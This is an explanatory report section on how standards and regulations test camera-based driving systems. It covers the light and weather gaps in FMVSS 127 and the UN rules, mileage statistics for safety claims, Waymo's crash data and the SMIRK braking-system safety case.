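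ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the network, specify the data needed to train and test it, and argue that the result is safe. If the design domain includes night driving, the data must include it too. Developers should consider robustness, among other properties, but they set their own target for it.

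UL 4600, an American standard, covers products that drive without human supervision, so supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD fall outside its main scope. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and lists topics the argument must address. It does not set a road test with a pass mark.

None of the five sets a minimum neuron coverage, a required robustness certificate or a limit on how much steering may change when an image brightens. A carmaker could use such results as evidence, but it would have to defend the limit it chose, which can be the hard part. Ghalan's steering limit of 0.84 degrees, for instance, depends on an assumption about how long a steering error lasts.

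### The US rule on automatic braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) covers automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the car to warn the driver and then stop or slow down without touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead.

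The rule sets light levels in lux, a unit for the amount of light falling on a surface. Full sun gives about 100,000 lux, a lit street perhaps 10 and a full moon a few tenths. Daylight tests take place at 2,000 lux or more and dark tests at 0.2 lux or less, not counting light from the car's own headlights. In the dark, the car has to pass once with its lower beams and once with its upper beams.

The main tests are:

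| Test | Speeds without help from the driver | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle ahead | 10 to 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 40 to 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Braking vehicle ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing from the right, aligned with the middle of the car | 10 to 60 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Daylight |
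| Adult standing in the road | 10 to 55 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 10 to 65 km/h | Daylight and dark |

In further tests at up to 100 km/h, the driver also brakes. The car must also not brake sharply for a steel plate on the road or the gap between two parked cars.

The system must also work in the dark when approaching another vehicle, but the no-contact tests for vehicles all take place by day. A car could therefore pass every test even if its system often misses parked cars on unlit roads.

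Testers may not drive within 25 degrees of directly towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. At the equinox in Madrid or Philadelphia, both near 40 degrees north, the sun is below that height for about 80 minutes after sunrise and another 80 before sunset, when many people drive to and from work. The rule also excludes testing in rain, fog, smoke or ash, and requires a dry road and clean sensors.

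The dry road makes the test easier for the camera as well as for the brakes. The track has a peak friction of 1.02, for which the braking part of the stopping-distance formula used earlier gives about 25 metres from 80 km/h. The wet-road friction of 0.25 gives 102 metres. In fog with a density of 0.03 per metre, an object keeps about 47% of its contrast at 25 metres and 5% at 102 metres. On a wet road, a car that stops in time on the track could have to detect the same obstacle from four times as far away, and through much more fog.

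One requirement in FMVSS 127 does apply to degraded cameras. The system must continuously check for malfunctions, including performance loss caused only by an obstructed sensor, and show the driver a warning light. Mud on the windscreen in front of the camera clearly counts. Fog and glare probably don't, because they don't obstruct the sensor and the performance requirements apply only in the rule's own test conditions. The warning failure at issue in NHTSA's Tesla investigation would therefore be hard to pursue under FMVSS 127, even if the rule covered FSD.

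### The light between the two levels

The daylight requirement in FMVSS 127 applies at any light level from 2,000 lux upwards. In US vehicle standards, "any" value in a range means that the car must be able to pass at every value, and the agency may choose which ones to test. The requirement resembles the statements that verifiers try to prove, because it covers the whole range. NHTSA can only sample those levels, but a carmaker can't legally tune its system to just one of them.

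The gap between the two ranges runs from 0.2 to 2,000 lux, a 10,000-fold increase in light. Dusk, dawn, most lit streets and many tunnels fall in this gap. Sunset gives several hundred lux, and half an hour later the level may be about 3 lux.

A braking system could pass all the tests in FMVSS 127 and still fail to detect pedestrians at every light level from 5 to 50 lux. Suppose it detects them reliably at 2,000 lux and at 0.2 lux, where its camera uses a long exposure and the headlights make the pedestrian the brightest thing in view. At 20 lux, the sky is still much brighter than the road, so the automatic exposure is too short and a person in a dark coat blends into the asphalt.

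One argument for the rule is that a camera that works in moonlight will often work under street lamps too, because it has more light. Testing two well-separated ranges also takes less work than testing ten. But Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in failures as brightness changed, so passing on both sides of a range is weak evidence that the system works within it. A brightness proof wouldn't show this either, because adding a constant to a daytime image doesn't reproduce dusk.

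The UN's braking rule for cars, Regulation No 152, has similar gaps. As issued in 2020, it sets test light above 1,000 lux for vehicles and above 2,000 lux for pedestrians, on a dry road with the target visible throughout. It accepts weaker performance in other conditions but doesn't allow the system to switch itself off in them. For the disturbances discussed so far, the track tests compare as follows:

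| Condition | FMVSS 127, vehicle ahead | FMVSS 127, pedestrian | UN No 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 lux or more | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Between 0.2 and 2,000 lux | Not tested | Not tested | Vehicles only, above 1,000 lux |
| 0.2 lux or less | Not tested | Three of six scenarios | Not tested |
| Low sun ahead | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fog or rain | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

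Repeatability is a plausible reason for the last two rows. Natural fog can thin within minutes, so two cars tested in it may not get the same test.

### A deadline that may move

Even this limited rule, FMVSS 127, doesn't bind anyone yet. It applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the delay is only a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

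NHTSA's reason is that, in its preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also proposes procedures for testing whether a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. The present text requires both but does not describe a test.

Carmakers opposed the rule from the start, and their trade group asked a federal court to review it in January 2025. The case was still on hold in spring 2026, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, which also gives NHTSA's original estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The group objected that it is unrealistic to require cars to stop from up to 100 km/h without hitting another vehicle, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year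 at industry request*. Safety campaigners called the proposed delay unnecessary, and Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes their complaint that the government is meanwhile speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars that depend on automatic braking.

The test results partly support both sides. They show that many cars would fail today, which is an argument for more time. They also show that buyers can't assume automatic braking will stop a car for a pedestrian at night, which is an argument for the rule.

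### Lane keeping and driver assistance

FMVSS 127 doesn't cover steering, and no other US safety standard limits how far a lane-keeping network may stray in fog. UN Regulation No 157 goes further. It applies to automated lane keeping, in which the car steers itself and the driver may stop watching the road until the system asks for a takeover. If the driver doesn't respond to a normal takeover request, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop the car.

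Regulation No 157 also requires a system limited to 60 km/h to detect vehicles at least 46 metres ahead. The carmaker must provide a way to recognise and respond to conditions that shorten this range, for example by slowing down, refusing to start or handing back control. With a one-second reaction time, the stopping-distance formula gives 36 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road and 74 metres on a wet one. To stop within 46 metres on the wet road, the car would have to slow to about 45 km/h.

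UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the terms for approving driver control assistance systems, which need constant supervision. It took effect on 22 September 2024. UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes these vehicle rules. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible and the carmaker has to describe the limits within which its system works. Such a description would answer part of what NHTSA has been asking Tesla, but it doesn't by itself show that the cameras can recognise those limits on the road.

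### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, unlike in Europe, the manufacturer itself declares that a vehicle meets every applicable federal standard. NHTSA doesn't approve the design before sale, but it buys and tests some cars afterwards. The declaration has legal force. When NHTSA explained the proposed delay, it said that cars makers could not self-certify would be "therefore prohibited from sale", according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026).

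Self-certification covers only functions that have a standard. No federal standard covers steering through fog, so a maker can sell a car without certifying how it steers in fog. If crashes follow, NHTSA has to show that the car has a safety defect. Its investigation of Tesla's FSD has already taken more than two years.

Under European type approval, a national authority checks a vehicle type before the maker may sell it, usually with tests by an accredited technical service. The authority must also be satisfied that later cars will match the approved type. Regulation 2018/858 brings UN rules into this system, either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules, according to a European Commission (2025) legislative proposal.

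An independent check before sale can catch a false claim, but the authority checks only whether the car meets the regulation. If the regulation requires braking tests only in bright light, approval shows only that the car passed in bright light. A type approval under Regulation No 152 and an American declaration under FMVSS 127 would be equally weak evidence about glare.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

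On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, which drive without a supervising human. It voted twice because the countries belong to two treaties. According to AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, members of a 1958 agreement, under which countries accept each other's approvals, voted unanimously in favour. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that added matching rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Neither set of rules covers assisted driving, such as supervised FSD.

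The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The forum expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. In the countries of the 1998 agreement, the text becomes binding only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft within 30 days, including on how it might relate to future US action. In June it withdrew its own proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The same day it proposed letting driverless cars do without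 a brake pedal, while keeping the existing limits on stopping distance.

The new UN rules have no equivalent to the two light levels in FMVSS 127. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said they rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to the summary of the parallel text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Makers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the vehicle must record safety data.

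This approach can cover every disturbance that a track test leaves out. If a robotaxi's design domain includes fog at dusk, its maker has to make the case that it is safe in those conditions. But two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. Under the 1958 agreement, one authority's approval opens the other members' markets, so a lenient authority would affect all of them. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept an approval, Britain's representative answered that it applied only to those that grant one. A guidance document is meant to make these judgements more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft prepared for a working-party session in September 2026, with advice on what counts as evidence.

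The European Union already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, three months before the UN vote.

China is basing mandatory national standards on the UN text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these will set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their design domain. According to a UN meeting document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Chinese standard is GB 44721:2026 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles. More detailed requirements could make assessors more likely to agree, but could also bring back gaps between the tested conditions.

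### Consumer ratings

Safety ratings have no legal force, but carmakers want high ratings and sometimes prepare for them before a law requires anything. NHTSA's five-star programme, which is separate from its mandatory standards, added lane-keeping assistance and pedestrian braking to its tests. After carmakers asked for more time, NHTSA postponed the additions by a year, to the 2027 model year (NHTSA, 2025).

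Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing body, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018. Some of those tests take place under street lighting, at a light level between those FMVSS 127 specifies. Before 2026, its standard braking tests required dry weather and more than a kilometre of visibility, so a car could earn five stars without a braking test in fog. For 2026, Euro NCAP regrouped its marks into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety, and gave more weight to whether assistance works beyond the standard test cases.

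## How much can tests and proofs contribute to a case for safety?

Under the UN rules of June 2026, the maker of a driverless car must present a safety case. The evidence in it can include tests on altered images, simulated drives, proofs about a network and miles driven on real roads, and each supports a different kind of claim.

### Failures, passes and proofs

A failed test shows that a fault exists if the image is valid and the pass rule is right. How the tester found the image doesn't matter, so a search like DeepTest's is a good way to look for faults. It can't show how often they would occur on the road, because it repeatedly distorts the same pictures instead of sampling the images a car would meet there.

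Passed tests can support a failure rate if the tester draws them at random from the conditions of real driving. Suppose a system fails a share p of such tests. The chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. After n passes and no failures, the tester can state with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

With 300 passes the limit is 1%. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), a message to a mailing list on system safety, responds to a colleague's calculation that 100 driverless cars could show within a year that they crash no more often than human drivers, if each covered 10,000 miles. Thomas replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

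Testers can measure the failure rate in each condition separately and weight the results by how common each condition is. Suppose that 90% of driving is in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in fog, and that tests find 0.01, 0.05 and 1 lane departures per 1,000 kilometres. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0235 per 1,000 kilometres, and fog accounts for 43% of it. This method takes far fewer kilometres than waiting for fog in ordinary driving, but its accuracy depends on how closely the test fog matches real fog.

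A proof about brightness changes to one image does not cover the next frame. Random sampling can partly fill this gap. If a developer draws 300 images at random from real drives and the proof succeeds on every one, then with 95% confidence it would hold for at least 99% of images from such drives. The developer still has to sample roads, but the proofs remove the need to sample brightness levels. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 300 consecutive frames would provide only as much evidence as a few random ones.

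### How far must a fleet drive without a death?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. A higher benchmark rate shortens the distance, to 250 million miles at a rate of 1.2 and 173 million at the 1994 rate of 1.73.

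| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles |
|---|---|
| No more than 77 injuries per 100 million miles, if it causes none | 3.9 million |
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, if it causes none | 275 million |
| The same limit on deaths for fog alone, if fog fills 1% of driving | 27.5 billion |
| A death rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion |

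The fog figure is 100 times the general one because only one mile in 100 is driven in fog. Waymo's fleet added 50 million driverless miles between April and June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, 27.5 billion miles would take almost 140 years. Human drivers may have a higher death rate in fog, which would make the target easier to meet, but even at three times the average rate, the fleet would need about 9 billion miles.

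A fleet without deaths is the best case, and one death raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The last row of the table allows for deaths, and its figure grows quickly as the two rates approach each other. Detecting an improvement of 5% instead of 20% would take 215 billion miles. Showing an improvement also takes more driving on safer roads. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where showing a reduction would take 6.62 billion test kilometres.

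### What weather did Waymo's miles include?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car hit and killed the rider, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The human benchmark counts deaths whoever is at fault. If this death is counted the same way, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is at least 1.7 per 100 million miles, so the record isn't yet enough to show that its cars beat the human rate of 1.09. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

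Injury crashes are common enough to compare. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports 0.42 per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Waymo had about 180 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a reduction of 82%, give or take about three percentage points due to chance. The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt, because Waymo compiles it from police reports and adds a 32% correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 75%.

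The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison over 50 million earlier miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, according to Clubic. Other critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with expensive sensors may crash less mainly because of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

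Neither comparison gives a separate rate for fog, rain or low sun. According to Auto.cz, Waymo warns that the areas where it operates get practically no snow. Its largest market by distance driven is Phoenix, which is in a desert. Kothari, writing for the car website InsideEVs, described the planned service in Washington, D.C., as Waymo's first in a region with frequent snowstorms.

Darkness is better covered. Waymo (2026) compared 127 million of its miles with human driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times of day. Its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes, and 189 of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. But these cars also have lidar and radar, so their record at night is little evidence about camera-only systems.

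A weakness in rare weather can also be hard to see in an overall figure. Suppose 1% of Waymo's miles were in fog. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 10 injury crashes at their average rate, and Waymo's cars about 2 at theirs. If the cars had no advantage in fog, they would have had about 10, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would have been 81% instead of 82%. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the related objection in Infobae's article that aggregated safety figures can play down unusual cases.

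### When the software changes

The mileage arithmetic assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but a software update can change it. Waymo's record goes back to 2019, so it combines many versions of the software. On the strictest view, each update restarts the count. If Waymo released one version a quarter and drove 50 million miles with each, three months without a death would only put an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles on the death rate, more than five times the human rate.

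That is too strict for a new alert sound but reasonable for a retrained network, in which every weight may have changed. A maker could instead count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. At 25%, 200 million old miles would add 50 million to the new ones. The maker would have to choose that percentage by judging how alike the two versions are, since no statistical rule sets it, and tests on recorded and simulated drives can inform the judgement. Waymo (2021) described a review in which staff from several departments compare each release with targets set in advance, before the fleet receives it.

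A bad update shows up sooner in counts of frequent events, such as injury crashes, than in deaths. At Waymo's average rate, 50 million miles produce about 34 injury crashes. If an update doubled that number, the change would be obvious within a quarter, but seven extra crashes could be chance. If the update doubled injury crashes only in fog, and 1% of the miles were in fog, it would add less than one crash a quarter. Crash counts would not reveal this, so the maker has to test for it before release.

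### A safety case for one braking system

Complete safety cases for driving networks are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a framework from the University of York that lists 34 items of evidence and documentation for a learned component.

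SMIRK's radar looks for objects ahead. If the car would reach one within four seconds, a camera network checks whether it is a pedestrian. If the network detects a pedestrian, an autoencoder compares that part of the picture with the training data. The system rejects unfamiliar shapes so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues call this check a safety cage. SMIRK's operational design domain is a rural road on a clear day with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It excludes fog, night and low sun.

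Test results support some of the claims in the case. Others rest on earlier work, discussion or an assumption:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The system detects pedestrians within 80 m in at least 93% of images | 94.4% in tests on new simulated images |
| It misses at most 7% within 50 m | 3.2% in the same tests |
| It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images | 0.15 per 1,000 |
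| 93% is the right target | An example in the AMLAS guidance, then checks in simulation |
| Four seconds is early enough to react | An earlier system's setting, then braking calculations |
| The team has identified the relevant hazards | A workshop |
| The requirements for the network are right | Inspections of the documents by people in the project |
| The safety requirements passed down from the whole system are correct | An explicit assumption, supported by the hazard analysis |

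The final tests were careful. Engineers who had not developed the network ran them, using simulated people who did not appear in its training images. But whether the system passes still depends on the team's choice of limit. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images, while the results use a limit of 3%. The complete system scored 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

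The safety cage caused most of those misses. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but also rejected 2,762 correct detections, which raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous needless braking is compared with missing a pedestrian. The team rated needless braking as hard for a driver to counteract, and assumed that a driver could still brake for a pedestrian the system had missed.

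The researchers then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, which they chose from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed down when it hit them at 58 km/h. This run still passed, because the test required only that the car start to brake. The 25 passes also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers chose the encounters for variety and not for how often they happen on roads.

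Much of the safety case would need reworking if the domain were extended to fog. The autoencoder runs only after the detection network has found a pedestrian, so if fog hides the person, neither network gives a warning. If the detection network does find a person in fog, the autoencoder may reject the image as unfamiliar and prevent the car from braking. An early version compared the whole image with the training data and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not reject simple shapes, so the researchers replaced it. Proofs could support one claim in an extended case, that detection holds at every strength of a disturbance on a given image. Borg and colleagues relied on tests because they considered them much more mature than proofs for networks of this kind.

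### No formula for a pedestrian

SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. An engineer understands this, but a verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs, such as "this image, brightened by any amount up to 100", and "every image that shows a pedestrian" doesn't qualify. SMIRK's camera has 360,960 pixels with three colour values each, which allows about 10^2,600,000 different images. Nobody has a formula that picks out the ones with a person in them, and the car could use such a formula instead of a network.

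Researchers work around this specification problem in ways that change what they can claim. Some start from a labelled image and prove that the network's answer stays the same when the image changes, but the proof covers only pedestrians in the image collection. Others let a simulator or an image generator define the pedestrian. SMIRK's simulated people come in eight versions, including one child, a boy, and its requirements cover only upright people. A proof over such images would be exact, but it would not cover someone who had fallen in the road.

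The third way is to write the requirement for the whole vehicle. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues have argued for this because "keep a minimum distance from every person" is easy to express in positions and speeds. Lane keeping suits the approach well because the room on each side of the car can be expressed as a number. For a camera system, however, the proof depends on an image generator or a perception contract.

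Choosing the output limit can also be a matter of judgement. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a warehouse robot could work safely with a lower detection threshold than a fast car needs. Tests and proofs cannot establish that a threshold is strict enough for a particular use.

### Do cars and aircraft need proofs at all?

One view is that a case for safety doesn't need a mathematical proof. Authorities have long accepted cars and aircraft without one, with good results. Engineers test a new aircraft's wing under more than the greatest load it should meet in service, and if it holds, they can infer that it will hold under smaller loads. Kalra and Paddock describe how makers test curtain airbags by measuring inflation time and capacity at a range of temperatures, then crashing cars in a laboratory. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes also supports this view, since nobody has proved anything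 comparable about a system of that size.

The opposing view is that these tests depend on assumptions that learned components break. Kalra and Paddock explain that an ordinary car part is much simpler than an autonomous vehicle, and engineers can define its operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. A wing that holds under a heavy load will also hold under a lighter one, but a steering network can pass at one brightness, fail at the next and pass again. Ghalan and colleagues summarise two papers by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner. In 2016, Koopman and Wagner examined where autonomous driving strains the V-model of ISO 26262, in which engineers write requirements for each part and later test the part against them. For a trained network, the training images largely take the place of written requirements. In 2018, Koopman and Wagner argued that tests of whole vehicles can't by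 themselves give enough confidence for deployment.

Aviation is also a weaker precedent for camera-only cars than it looks. Authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which no maker attempts. Makers instead argue from the design, using parts with known failure rates, backup units that fail independently, and software that engineers check against written requirements. A camera-only car lacks much of this support in fog, because fog degrades all its outward-facing cameras at once and every car with the same software may make the same mistake.

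So the second view is right that testing practice doesn't transfer unchanged, but this doesn't show that proof would solve the problem. A proof needs a defined set of images and a limit on the output, and the specification problem affects both requirements. Testing and proof both lack a list of the conditions that matter, and proofs don't help to decide what belongs on it.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain when driverless cars go on sale, whatever the method. They recommend pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as evidence arrives. Revising rules this way requires good data from the road. IIHS president David Harkey said after the institute's study that current data collection isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion, according to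 Infobae. For fog and glare, regulators would also need the miles driven in each condition to calculate crash rates from crash reports.
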